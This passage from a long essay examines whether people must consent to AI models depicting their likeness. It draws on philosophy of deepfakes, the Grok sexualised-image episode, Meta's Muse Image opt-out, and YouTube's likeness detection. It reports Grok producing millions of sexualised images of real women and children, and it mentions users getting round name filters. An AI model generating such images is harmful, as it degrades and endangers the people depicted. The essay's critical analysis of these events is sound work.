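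A developer who asked the nurse for a similar permission could offer her little in place of the committee. A biobank donor knows that her sample will be used only for research, by researchers who had to apply, whereas people use a public image generator for whatever purposes they choose. Automated filters check their requests, but the company that benefits from those requests writes the rules, which usually cover general categories such as nudity rather than what the nurse agreed to. The company can also change the rules, as OpenAI did with Sora's ban on uploading photographs of people.

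The outputs also differ. A study of thousands of tissue samples usually produces findings about a disease, which readers have no reason to connect with any particular donor. A generated picture of the nurse is about her, which is probably why somebody made it. She would be taking a more personal risk than the donor, with weaker supervision and usually for a less important purpose.

The biobank comparison thus supports part of the sceptics' conclusion. If the nurse agreed today to be depicted by a public model, she would be giving something close to blanket consent, and there are good reasons to doubt that this would be valid for realistic depictions of her. But a company that runs a model on its own servers could fix the purposes for which people may depict her, let outsiders audit the requests and ask her again before changing the rules. Her consent would then be open-ended in roughly the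 way a biobank donor's is. This arrangement would be expensive, and it could not cover a model that anyone can download.

### Duties and limits

Barocas and Nissenbaum draw a more general lesson from medicine, where experts judge a study's risks to be reasonable before a volunteer sees the consent form, so her signature isn't her only protection. For personal data, consent and anonymity have had to provide all the protection, and a company that obtains consent or anonymizes the data may do almost anything with it. Barocas and Nissenbaum want society to decide which choices companies may offer people before anyone is asked to choose.

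Solove turns a similar idea into legal duties. He would recognise a category between consent and its absence, "murky consent", that gives a company only a weak and restricted licence. The company would have to:

- ask in a way that suits the risk, so that a notice might do for a trivial use, while a dangerous one would need warnings and steps that slow people down;
- keep to what people reasonably expect, whatever they clicked;
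- put their interests before its own;
- avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society.

The second duty would affect generative models most immediately. Solove gives the example of a company that adds AI training to its privacy notice. If people would not reasonably expect that use, neither their silence nor a click would permit it. Meta would presumably have had trouble defending its default for public Instagram profiles.

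The duty about risk applies even when people consent. As Solove observes, people may choose to become firefighters, but they can't consent to being put at risk by flammable products. Supermarkets may sell them unhealthy food but not tainted food. For likenesses, limits that protect third parties are the easiest to justify. If the actor's replica deceives voters, he can't waive their complaint, so a law against deceiving them doesn't override any choice that was his to make. A ban on permanent likeness licenses is harder to justify because it mainly protects the actor from his own decision.

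Solove wants companies to be unsure whether their licence is valid, so that they handle data cautiously. This makes sense for an app that has collected a million photographs through its terms of service. This uncertainty is less attractive to an actor who makes a living from his face, since a studio will pay less for a licence that a court might later set aside. Solove's exception for clear consent would help the actor if a court agreed that his consent was clear.

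Pistilli and Trevelin are less specific about remedies. They want developers to choose defaults that protect privacy and to design systems that need to ask for consent less often, and they want regulators to make companies prove that they comply. They don't propose abolishing consent, but they leave open which other ethical frameworks should supplement or partly replace it.

### Collective decisions

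Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that the law should stop treating data mainly as a matter between one person and one company. In one of her examples, Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the pictures to train a tattoo recognition system, which the police then use to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result, but nobody asked Ben, and stronger rights for Adam would not have helped Ben. Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company *vertical* and his relation to Ben and everyone else with that tattoo *horizontal*, and individual consent deals only with the vertical one.

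Viljoen's other main example compares two organisations that record how much water each household uses. One is a company that might sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers, and the other is a public authority that needs the information to share out water fairly in a drought. If both asked for consent in the same way, a test based on consent would treat them alike, despite their very different purposes. Offering households payment or a way to opt out doesn't give them a say in those purposes. She would give them that say through democratic institutions, and suggests that statistical agencies and public libraries could take on some of the work.

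She was writing about data in general, but some decisions about likenesses have the same structure. Whether a popular image tool should accept photographs of strangers affects the nurse, her patients and everyone else who has a picture online. Individual consent could not settle the question, because a user who accepts the tool's terms can then use it on people who never saw those terms. The performers' unions already make some collective decisions, but only for performers. Viljoen criticises proposals for private data trusts on similar grounds, because the trusts often represent the people who supply the data but not the people it will be used on.

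The nurse might not be reassured if decisions about her likeness were made democratically. Viljoen accepts that a properly governed public body may collect data even from people who object. That is plausible for data about water use in a drought, but a majority who liked making videos of each other might outvote people who hated the idea. Viljoen's theory does leave individuals some rights of their own, including rights over unique biometric identifiers when others use them to identify or verify a person. A face can be such an identifier, but imitating the nurse is different from identifying her, so she would need a further argument to get a veto.

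### People who want to license themselves

All of these proposals could frustrate people who, like Tracy Fetter, are content to license their likeness on broad terms. In *Context, Consent, and Control*, Salvaggio (2024) describes conversations about AI with artists, officials, librarians and many others. Many of them wanted no part in training systems that mechanise creative work, but he notes that others may be fine with any use of their photographs. It would be odd to tell people in the second group that they can't really consent to this.

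Solove argues that people rarely know enough or deliberate enough, and companies often manipulate them, so a law that cancelled every flawed consent would leave people few decisions of their own. He therefore keeps consent in a weakened form. Viljoen recognises a similar conflict in her own theory, since restricting the collection of data about early pregnancy would protect some women but hinder others who want to share it with a fertility app.

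The sceptics can reply that limiting the effect of a licence is different from banning the licence. Suppose Fetter could withdraw at any time, and no clause in her contract could extend her permission to fraud or to nudity she had never discussed. She could still make an avatar and be paid for it, though probably less, because advertisers value certainty. Fetter and Jacqmein might well disagree about whether the protection was worth the lower pay.

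## The view that only particular depictions need consent

A biographer can describe an actor's divorce without asking him, and a cartoonist doesn't need the prime minister's permission to draw her as a vulture. If people could veto depictions of themselves, most biography would be flattering and there would be little satire or investigative news. Nobody needs permission to imagine a real person either.

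People who hold the third view argue that if anyone is free to describe, draw or imagine the nurse, then nobody wrongs her merely by building a model that could depict her. She has a complaint only when somebody uses the model to make a depiction that requires her consent. A sexual picture would, but a picture of her as an astronaut probably would not.

Artists have never been completely free to draw other people as they like. Bariach and colleagues trace legal disputes over likeness back to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised illustrations of a famous actress on her deathbed. But the court acted against those particular pictures, and artists remained free to draw her in other ways.

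In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) similarly argues that the technology behind deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with machine learning, is morally suspect but not wrong in itself, since it can also restore a voice to someone who has lost theirs to illness. She compares it to chainsaws, which people don't condemn even though they can do great harm. She admits that the comparison is imperfect, because chainsaws have an innocent main purpose, whereas deepfake technology is mainly meant to produce footage that isn't genuine.

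If a model's ability to depict people does not wrong anyone, defenders of this view need to explain which depictions do. Most of the philosophical work on this question is about deepfakes, especially sexual ones.

### Depictions that reach an audience

Rini and Cohen (2022) argue in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that a fake can wrong someone even when nobody believes it. They retell a legend about Lyndon Johnson, the future American president, who supposedly told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. The aide protested that no one would believe it. Johnson knew that, but he wanted to make his opponent deny it.

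In their updated version, somebody makes a deepfake of the act. Most viewers realise it is fake, but journalists keep hinting at it and comedians keep joking about it until the politician has to deny it on live television. Rini and Cohen call this *illocutionary harm*, the harm of being illegitimately forced to say something. This is why labelling a video as fake may not be enough. Fakes whose content is true can also cause this harm. If an actress is gay but has never said so publicly, a fabricated video of her announcing it forces her to either confirm it or lie.

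The account has more difficulty distinguishing fakes from permissible acts. Johnson's rumour needed no picture, and an accurate newspaper story can also force a politician to discuss something he would rather avoid. The account therefore needs a way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate pressure, which the idea of forced speech doesn't provide by itself.

The person depicted can also be the audience. In one experiment that Rini and Cohen cite, participants watched doctored footage in which they appeared to cheat at gambling. They were then willing to confess in writing to something they hadn't done, and many made up reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine someone steadily altering the videos that a victim's friends share, until she no longer trusts her own memory. They present this as the most speculative of the harms they describe.

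De Ruiter puts less weight on consequences and more on the will of the person depicted. She begins with Kant's principle that nobody may treat people merely as means. To explain why faces and voices matter so much, she adds that other people recognise and respond to us through them, and that how we appear to others partly determines who we are socially. Women who found themselves in deepfake pornography described wanting to shout "That's not me!" De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to *digital self-representation*, which others violate when they manipulate someone's face or voice in realistic footage to portray her in a way she would object to. Whether the footage is wrong also depends on whether it deceives viewers and on what its maker intended.

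This explains why the same technique can help a patient who wants his voice back and seriously wrong a woman whose classmate puts her in a pornographic video. It works less well for public figures. In a 2018 video, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the words as a warning about deepfakes. Anyone who watches to the end knows it is fake, and its purpose was good. Yet if Obama had objected, de Ruiter's right would apparently have forbidden it, and politicians object to a great deal of good satire. She says that people aren't entitled to control everything others do with their image online, but she draws the limit at realism, so her view protects cartoons but not realistic satire that its subject objects to. Statutes often make exceptions for satire partly for this reason.

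### Pictures that nobody else sees

Suppose a man uses the nurse's public photographs to make a pornographic video of her, with software that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else can ever see it. The philosopher Carl Öhman devised this case, and *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick 2026) discusses it at length. Öhman expects most people to say that the man has done something wrong. But most people also think it is permissible for him to fantasise about her, and it is hard to say why using the software is morally different if the video can never affect her.

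Öhman answers that it adds nothing if we consider only these two people. The difference appears when we look at the wider practice. Men make most of these videos, mostly of women, and the practice helps degrade women as a group, which sexual fantasy in general does not. This would explain why a pornographic deepfake of a famous actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician.

On Öhman's account, the nurse herself has little to complain about, since the wrong is mainly to women collectively. Kirkpatrick adds that such a video would also wrong a rich, powerful man, which gender oppression can't explain. Öhman also considers a man who privately draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen. Whether this is wrong, on his view, depends on whether such drawing plays a part in oppression in the man's society, so the same drawing could be innocent in one country and wrong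 in another.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) looks for a complaint that the person depicted, in particular, can make. She starts with a case in which the owner of a holiday flat hides a camera and films his guests having sex. The sex is permissible but the filming is not, because the guests never consented to being filmed. Making a sexual image of someone therefore requires consent separate from consent to the act.

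She then argues that a deepfake can be an image *of* someone in the same two ways as a photograph. People may be able to identify the person depicted, and the image may also have what Benn calls a material connection to her, because it derives from a photograph taken with her in front of the camera. Photographers have retouched portraits since Victorian times, and there is no sharp point at which a doctored photograph stops being a picture of its subject. Adding sexual content to an innocent photograph makes it pornography, much as moving a nude of Marilyn Monroe from *Life* to *Hustler* might. Making it then requires consent, whether or not anyone shares it.

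Benn's account explains why a woman can object to a sexual picture made from a photograph of her body in which nobody could recognise her. The account has difficulty with pictures that have only a very weak connection to the photograph. Suppose someone takes the skin colour for a pornographic image from one pixel of the nurse's holiday photograph. Benn thinks this link is perhaps too weak to require the nurse's consent, but she doesn't say how strong a link must be to require it.

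Benn notes that if the chain from photograph to output never breaks, everyone whose pictures trained a generative model might be able to object whenever somebody used it to make any pornography. Nobody could get consent from all of them each time, so a developer would have to ask everyone before training or prevent the model from making pornography. It seems more reasonable to say that the chain does break. The nurse could then object to a sexual picture of herself, but not to one of an invented woman whose elbow is partly based on hers.

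Benn suggests that consent may also be needed to use someone's image in an advertisement, to illustrate a story about obesity, or to make a fake political speech. In each case, the need for consent comes from the picture's content, context or use. This is probably the most useful version of the third view, since it can explain why the nurse has a claim over some pictures of herself but not all.

### Can making without sharing be wrong?

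Kirkpatrick thinks a depiction can wrong someone without harming them, and he doesn't restrict this to sexual pictures. He compares such depictions to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are out, damages nothing and is never discovered has still wronged you, because it was up to you who came in. Philosophers call this a *bare wronging*. Kirkpatrick argues that people likewise have an interest in deciding who does what with their image, and that this interest matters even when no harm would come to them.

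Kirkpatrick's most original case involves an actor in pornographic films. Somebody hires a body double to re-enact one of the actor's published scenes frame by frame, then uses software to put the actor's face on the double. The video depicts only what the actor did and had already made public. Kirkpatrick thinks it wrongs him anyway, and compares it to a creditor forging a debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the £50 owed. The debt is real, but the decision to sign still belongs to the debtor. Accounts based on false impressions or lost privacy have trouble explaining this wrong.

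He acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" with people who regard a private deepfake as an extension of sexual fantasy. He quotes the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who find it "not obvious" that making such a video and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

The stalemate matters less in practice than in philosophy, because no real software offers Öhman's guarantees. A file on a colleague's phone can leak, or his girlfriend can find it. By making it, he exposes the nurse to a risk she never accepted, purely for his own pleasure, whereas a fantasy exposes her to no comparable risk. Even someone who thinks only harm matters can therefore object to nearly every private sexual deepfake that people make. Whether a deepfake that no one else could ever see would wrong her is still an open question.

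### The comparison with drawing

Kirkpatrick's argument also casts doubt on the starting point of the third view. If making an unauthorised deepfake resembles trespass, it is unclear why a hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a photograph. Kirkpatrick wants to allow that painting, along with drawing a crude caricature of a politician, taking a stranger's photograph to the hairdresser, and using a yearbook picture for private sexual fantasy.

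He solves this by distinguishing *depiction* from *simulation*. A painter interprets her subject through her skill and perception, so the picture is her statement about him. Someone who makes a deepfake feeds the subject's biometric data, such as the measurements of his face, into software that produces a performance he never gave. The yearbook case differs from both because a private thought produces nothing outside the thinker's mind. On this account, the freedom to draw people doesn't extend to generating simulations of them. Adding a label or watermark doesn't make a deepfake permissible, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery permissible.

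The distinction has odd results. If only the process matters, a skilled painter's lifelike picture is permissible, while a crude cartoon from an image model may not be. Yet the nurse would surely mind a realistic painting of herself in a humiliating scene far more than a silly cartoon. The astronaut picture in her leaving card would also wrong her if nobody had asked her, however kindly her colleagues meant it. The wrong might be very slight, like stepping on someone's lawn, but then authority over one's image explains little about why sexual deepfakes are so serious. Kirkpatrick treats the harm deepfakes do as a further wrong, which seems to account for most of the difference between them and the astronaut picture.

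It is also unclear whether the argument applies before anyone makes a depiction. Kirkpatrick says that people have an interest in deciding whether their biometric data becomes raw material for generating new performances. That could cover training a model on the actor's films, which would bring his view close to that of the performers' unions. But all his examples of wrongdoing involve a particular picture or video that somebody made, and none shows that a person is wronged when a model can depict them but no user has asked it to.

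### The free speech case

Civil libertarians have a political reason for requiring consent only for particular depictions. Anyone whose consent is required for a depiction can prevent it. A corrupt mayor would refuse permission for a comedy sketch about his bribes or a film reconstructing a meeting he denies attending. If developers needed everyone's consent before a model could depict them, the mayor could block the sketch by refusing once, before anyone had written it.

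Some writers go further and defend at least some sexual deepfakes. *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023), an essay from the Centre for Free Expression, a Canadian free speech organisation, accepts that people may experience such videos as distressing, as a violation of their sexual autonomy or as a threat to their livelihood. But it argues that there are equally legitimate ways to understand them, including as sexual fantasy and as part of remix culture, and it questions whether criminal law is the best response. *Addressing deepfake porn doesn’t require new criminal laws*, from FIPA, a Canadian information and privacy group, argues that falsely depicting someone as sexually active is not self-evidently sexual violence, even when the fake distresses her. It also mentions a proposal to delay new laws until researchers know more about the effects on the people depicted.

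These are mostly arguments about punishment. Somebody could oppose sending the nurse's colleague to prison and still think he needed her permission. The appeal to fantasy is also weaker than the appeal to satire, because a sketch about the mayor's bribes has to be about the mayor, whereas a sexual fantasy could use an invented face. If the maker insists on using *her* face, it is hard to see why her refusal shouldn't matter. Rini and Cohen observe that people who request these videos ask for particular women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances. They think this supports the feminist claim that, for at least some men, power over the woman is part of the attraction.

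This suggests that the freedom to depict people is less valuable for some kinds of picture than for others, as we would expect if the third view is right. It doesn't weaken the case for satire and reporting, where the people with the most to hide have the strongest motive to refuse consent.

### A threat before any picture exists

Comparisons with drawing leave out the skill and time that drawing takes. Few of the nurse's colleagues could draw a convincing obscene picture of her, and fewer would be willing to spend a week doing it. Bariach and colleagues point out that anyone who can read and has internet access can now generate a likeness of a person a model has already learned. Rini and Cohen concede that forged letters and rumours could already cause several of the harms they describe, but argue that easily made deepfakes make them "a much more realistic threat to ordinary lives". They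 expected the culprits to include "rivalrous coworkers, jilted lovers, bored teenagers".

The main objection to the third view builds on this. Perhaps nobody will ever make a fake of the nurse, but if anyone annoyed with her could make one tonight, she has reason to lock her profile, avoid cameras at parties and be careful about whom she turns down for a date. She has to take these precautions before any picture exists, so a rule about particular pictures doesn't compensate her for them. Some political philosophers would add that she is less free simply because she depends on other people's restraint, even if all of them turn out to be decent.

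In the winter of 2025 to 2026, it became clear how many people would use such an ability if it were easy enough. Users of the social network X can post requests to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, they gained a feature for altering real photographs. Many asked Grok to undress the women and children in the photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses.

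The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, about 140 a minute. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had estimated 3 million sexualised images over an 11-day period, including 23,000 of children.

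According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the nonprofit used an AI-assisted analysis to classify 20,000 of Grok's images, found that 65% were sexualised, and extrapolated that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million. Its share is higher than the newspaper's partly because it counted men and children as well as women. Neither estimate measures the number of victims, since users could request many pictures of the same woman. But both estimates put the number of images in the millions, which is enough for the objection.

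Grok also posted its results publicly. Much of the philosophical debate depends on the difference between making a picture and sharing it, but a single request to Grok did both. The user didn't have to look at the picture and then decide whether to humiliate the woman by sharing it.

Victims and regulators in many countries protested. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. Engadget noted reports that Grok's separate app would still make such edits.

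### Controlling outputs instead

Defenders of the third view can reply that Grok's users made particular depictions that plainly needed consent, and that the remedy is to stop a tool from making them. Asking the nurse beforehand whether she agreed to be representable would not have protected her, because users supplied the photographs and it made no difference whether the model had ever learned her face. The threat was the tool's ability to alter anyone's picture, which no individual's refusal could remove. A safeguard that refuses to undress people in photographs protects her without anyone having to ask her, and it still allows depictions of the astronaut and the corrupt mayor. Its main drawback is that adults who want such pictures of themselves have to get them elsewhere.

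For sexual pictures this reply seems right, as long as the safeguard is in place before the feature is released. X tightened its restrictions 16 days after releasing the feature, and by then Grok had posted millions of images. Charging for the feature reduced how many people could misuse it but didn't limit what they could make. A safeguard also has to check the finished picture, not just the request. Bariach and colleagues warn that image models can produce demeaning pictures even from innocent prompts, because the web pictures they learned from are often demeaning.

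Safeguards work less well when the wrong isn't visible in the depiction. A video of the nurse recommending a vaccine looks the same whether or not she agreed to appear in it. The same is true of Benn's examples of advertisements and political speeches, and of much of what Jacqmein disliked about his avatar's work. A company could refuse to generate realistic endorsements by real people, but that would also stop the nurse from making one herself. It could ask for proof that she agreed, but that would require prior consent for a whole class of depictions. Or it could take the user's word and remove the video if she complains, but then she would have to find the video herself.

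The nurse would also still depend on somebody's restraint. Good filters would protect her from strangers only while the company kept them, and it took just one day for X's users to gain the feature that exposed her. A legal duty to keep such filters would make her more secure. Her colleague could still train an adapter on his own computer if he were determined enough, just as a determined person could forge a letter. Few people think that pen manufacturers need her consent because of the letter. The case for asking her is stronger when a company offers to alter her photograph for anyone who types a sentence, but she has most reason to ask that company to refuse such requests.

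## The view that a right to opt out is enough

Some companies already let people refuse in advance. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that could depict many public figures from their names alone. OpenAI had tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E models from making any such picture. For the new generator, it blocked sexual and hateful pictures, among others, and announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that public figures could opt out of being depicted. People who think this is enough believe a model may depict anyone who hasn't refused, as long as filters stop the worst pictures of everybody.

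Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave reasons for preferring an opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that broad bans feel safe partly because nobody notices the jokes and history lessons they prevent. She also didn't want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" to protect, and said that anyone its models can depict could join the opt-out list. An opt-out also lets an actor who enjoys appearing in strangers' jokes keep doing so, while a ban would exclude everyone.

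The other main argument is about scale. LAION-5B, a dataset developers used to train Stable Diffusion, contains 5.85 billion items, according to DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed*. Looking at one item per second without a break would take about 185 years. Many of the pictures show people whom the captions don't name, so a developer would have to identify them before asking permission, perhaps by running facial recognition on a large part of the web. Many of these people might not mind being included anyway. Defenders of opt-out conclude that requiring consent first would in practice be a ban.

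When asking everyone is difficult, a developer can try not to depict the people it hasn't asked, as OpenAI did for public figures with DALL·E. The difficulty therefore doesn't by itself justify treating them as willing. Either default will go against some people's wishes.

### When silence counts as agreement

Suppose a ward manager tells a staff meeting that she will pin up a group photograph on Friday unless somebody objects. A nurse hears this, knows that a word to the manager would be enough to stop it, and keeps quiet. Most people would say the nurse has agreed. A colleague who was on holiday has not, because he never heard the announcement. Nor would the nurse have agreed if objecting had meant filling in a long form, or if the manager had pinned up the picture before mentioning it.

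Silence can therefore express consent if a person is told what her silence will permit, can easily refuse and has enough time to do so. The stakes also matter. Silence at a meeting might count as consent to something minor, such as a noticeboard, but nobody would infer consent to an operation from it.

### Muse Image

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, which lets users generate pictures of people by tagging their public Instagram accounts. Account holders who objected had to opt out or make their profiles private. Meta excluded private accounts and those of people under 18, according to FOX 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026).

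Meta suggested fairly ordinary uses for the tool, such as designing an event invitation or mocking up a joint creative project, in a passage quoted by Tubefilter (2026). It told Axios that the tool had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people" (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*). In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta later said it had wanted to offer a useful tool and to give people control over whether others could use their public content in this way. People had, after all, chosen to make these photographs public, and anyone who minded could turn the feature off.

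Critics mostly objected to the default. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told Axios that people shouldn't wake up to find that their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The talent agency CAA wanted artists to give documented consent on their own terms and to be able to monitor what people made. According to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), SAG-AFTRA called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. In the meantime, it urged all Instagram users to opt out. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that the Australian MP Allegra Spender opted out immediately.

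On 10 July Meta withdrew the tagging feature, conceding that it had "missed the mark". It kept the rest of Muse Image, including the ability to work from photographs that users supply.

Whether the nurse's silence during those three days amounted to consent depends on whether she had notice, a workable way to refuse, and time to act. She had little notice, because Meta didn't tell people when someone used their photographs, and she might never have heard of the feature unless she followed technology news. Refusing was easy for those who knew how. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* describes a page in Instagram's settings with separate switches for posts and reels. But Meta was still rolling out those switches after the feature went live, so some people could not find them. The Free Press Journal also reported one user's complaint that the switch kept turning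 itself back on, although a single complaint doesn't show that this was common. She had no time to opt out before people could use her photographs, because the feature worked from the day it launched. Opting out later did not delete pictures that people had already made.

The argument from scale was also weak in Meta's case. A developer that collects pictures from all over the web cannot contact the people in them, but Meta runs Instagram and can message every account holder. It could have asked each of them and left out everyone who didn't reply. Users would then have had far fewer accounts to tag, at least at first, which would have been a drawback for Meta but wouldn't have made asking impossible.

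The withdrawal is weaker evidence of what most people wanted. According to PPC Land, Meta did not disclose how many pictures users had made or how many accounts they had tagged. The loudest critics were actors, politicians and campaigners, who have more reason than most to guard their likeness. The law firm CMS observed in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the underlying technology was not particularly new. People could already upload a photograph of an acquaintance to other image tools, but Meta's version invited them to do it and presented the acquaintance as having no objection.

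Meta could have offered a better opt-out by announcing the feature to every account holder a month ahead, letting them refuse with one tap, and notifying them of each picture with an option to delete it. The silence of someone who had read the announcement would then mean roughly what the nurse's silence meant at the staff meeting, though it would still mean nothing if the person had never opened the announcement.

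Defenders of opt-out can also reply that they never needed to treat silence as consent. If people may make harmless depictions of each other without asking, as the third view holds, then an opt-out gives the nurse more control than she was entitled to. This is probably the most defensible version of the position, but it depends on filters removing every kind of picture that does need consent, and filters have trouble with pictures such as fake endorsements, where the wrong isn't visible.

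### What a registry does

Instagram's switches controlled one route into one company's model. For a refusal to apply more widely, somebody has to keep a registry of people who have refused, which companies can check.

To enrol in a registry of faces, the nurse would prove who she is. Software would then convert pictures of her face into a template, a set of numbers it can compare with other faces, and store it. It could do the same with a recording of her voice. A company that uses the registry would compare each new face it handles with the stored templates and, if one is similar enough, block the picture or ask somebody to review it. The company could run this check when it assembles the training data, when a user makes a request, or when the model has finished a picture.

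Spawning, a start-up, works to remove pictures from training data. It built a search engine for LAION-5B called Have I Been Trained? and a "do not train" registry. According to The Decoder, Spawning announced in December 2022 that Stability AI would take these refusals into account when it trained the third version of its model, Stable Diffusion. People had until 3 March 2023 to register.

Spawning's registry lists works, not people, so someone who wants to refuse has to find each picture first. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* recounts how, in 2022, a woman using the name Lapine found a photograph of her face in an AI training dataset. Her doctor had taken it in 2013, and she had signed a form saying it was only for her medical file. The doctor had since died, and the photograph had somehow reached the web and then the dataset. Lapine learned there was something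 to refuse only because she searched.

Even a registry that recognised faces would have to be very thorough at this stage. If the actor has 20,000 captioned pictures online and the software finds 95% of them, the remaining 1,000 would still put him above the imitation threshold for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The nurse was never above it, so removing her pictures would make little difference to her.

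A company can instead block requests, for example by refusing any prompt that contains the actor's name. This is easy and doesn't require his biometric data, though a user may get round it by describing his most famous role. Blocking the nurse's name would be useless, since her name isn't linked to her likeness in the model, and it would inconvenience everybody else with that name.

Checking the finished picture covers both of them, but only if the company knows what they look like. In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a test of such checks using requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of the 685 forbidden pictures the model generated, checks on the request would have caught 77.2%, checks on the image 87.3%, and at least one of the two 96.1%. In a slower mode that reasons before drawing, the model made forbidden pictures less often, but the checks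 caught only 87.5% of those it did make. The test covered OpenAI's rules in general. Enforcing a personal refusal is harder in one respect, because software can recognise a nude without knowing who it shows, but it has to identify a person to tell whether they have opted out.

OpenAI doesn't mention an opt-out list in that document or in its later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, so it is unclear whether the 2025 list still operates. The list was also hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's reasons for allowing pictures of public figures, which was to permit satire and political speech, because a corrupt mayor could join it to avoid being depicted. When the policy appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" to join.

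### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube runs the most developed scheme based on faces. It searches uploaded videos for fakes but has no control over who generates them. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the scheme worked in November 2026. To enrol, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel. She agrees to biometric searching, submits a government identity document and records a short video of her face, then waits up to five days for verification. YouTube makes a template from the video and scans each new upload once for matches. It doesn't scan older videos.

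When YouTube finds a match, she can ask it to remove the video, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses her own footage, or leave it up. YouTube considers whether the video is parody or satire before removing it. Since August 2026 she has also been able to make a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on one of four grounds:

- she explicitly consented;
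- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest;
- nobody altered it or made it with AI;
- her likeness isn't in it.

These grounds answer part of the objection about the mayor, because he can enrol and still lose a dispute over a comedy sketch. They also change the default for anyone who enrols. Before the nurse enrols, people can post fakes of her until she finds them and complains. Afterwards, someone who wants to keep a realistic fake online may have to show that she agreed to it. But she can only refuse, whereas the owner of a copyrighted song can leave a video up and take a share of its earnings (Rijo, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, 2026).

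YouTube widened access in stages, starting in October 2025 with members of its Partner Program, which had about 4 million creators according to Techlicious (2026). It added a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, entertainers and their agencies in April, and every creator aged 18 or over from May, though the feature still isn't available in some countries. The number of people who have enrolled could be very different from the number eligible. The nurse would have to open a channel first, whereas Hollywood celebrities can use the tool without a YouTube account, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026).

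Voice detection is at an earlier stage. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in September that YouTube was adding voice matching to make its likeness detection more accurate, while *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) described voice matching as still to come. TikTok was testing its own detection tool by July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

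### Wrong matches

Face matching makes mistakes, and a larger registry gives it more chances to make them. Suppose a million people have enrolled, and a company compares the face of someone who hasn't enrolled with all of their templates. Let *p* be the chance that the software wrongly matches her with any one template, and *N* the number of templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is

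1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at one in a million, this comes to about 63%, because the software makes a million comparisons for every face and is wrong, on average, in one of them. If *p* is one in a hundred million, the chance falls to about 1%. Even then, a service that checked a million such faces a day would wrongly match about 10,000 of them.

These numbers are assumptions, and real comparisons aren't fully independent, since someone with an enrolled twin will be matched far more often than most people. A company can reduce wrong matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but it will then miss more fakes. Since generated likenesses can differ from the original, a strict system could miss a picture that the nurse's colleagues would recognise at once.

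The harm from a wrong match depends on what the system does with it. On YouTube, the enrolled person sees the video in a review queue and can dismiss it. An image generator that blocked matches automatically would stop a woman from editing her own holiday photograph if it mistook her for an enrolled stranger, and she might have to send in her passport to prove her identity. Generators could avoid much of this problem for famous people. If a user types an actor's name, the company needs to compare the result only with that actor's template, so *N* is one. It can't narrow the comparison this way for an uploaded photograph of someone it can't name.

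### Handing over a face to protect it

To stop companies from using her face, the nurse has to give one of them her identity document and a video of her face. TechRadar reported that creators disliked the document requirement. According to Malwarebytes, privacy advocates warned that the scheme could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies.

YouTube has good reason to check identity. If anyone could enrol any face, a stalker could enrol the nurse's and receive a list of new videos she appeared in. The list might include genuine footage, since YouTube warns that the tool sometimes picks up real faces. Impostors could also use false claims to block videos of other people.

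The company promises to delete the template, the verification video and the stored name when a user turns the feature off, and otherwise to keep them for no more than three years after she last signed in. It also promises not to train Google's generative models on the data without her consent, and it asks for a separate, optional permission to use her template to improve the detection software. Another optional permission lets Google use stored selfie videos to improve methods such as age estimation. People who are happy to give one of these permissions may lose track of the others. If the database leaked, a user couldn't replace her face as she could a password.

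One person's refusal also affects people who haven't enrolled. To find the nurse, YouTube has to scan the other faces in newly uploaded videos, including children's. It says that it discards this data immediately and cannot use it to identify anyone who hasn't signed up. Children can't enrol themselves, so YouTube scans their faces without searching for fakes of them.

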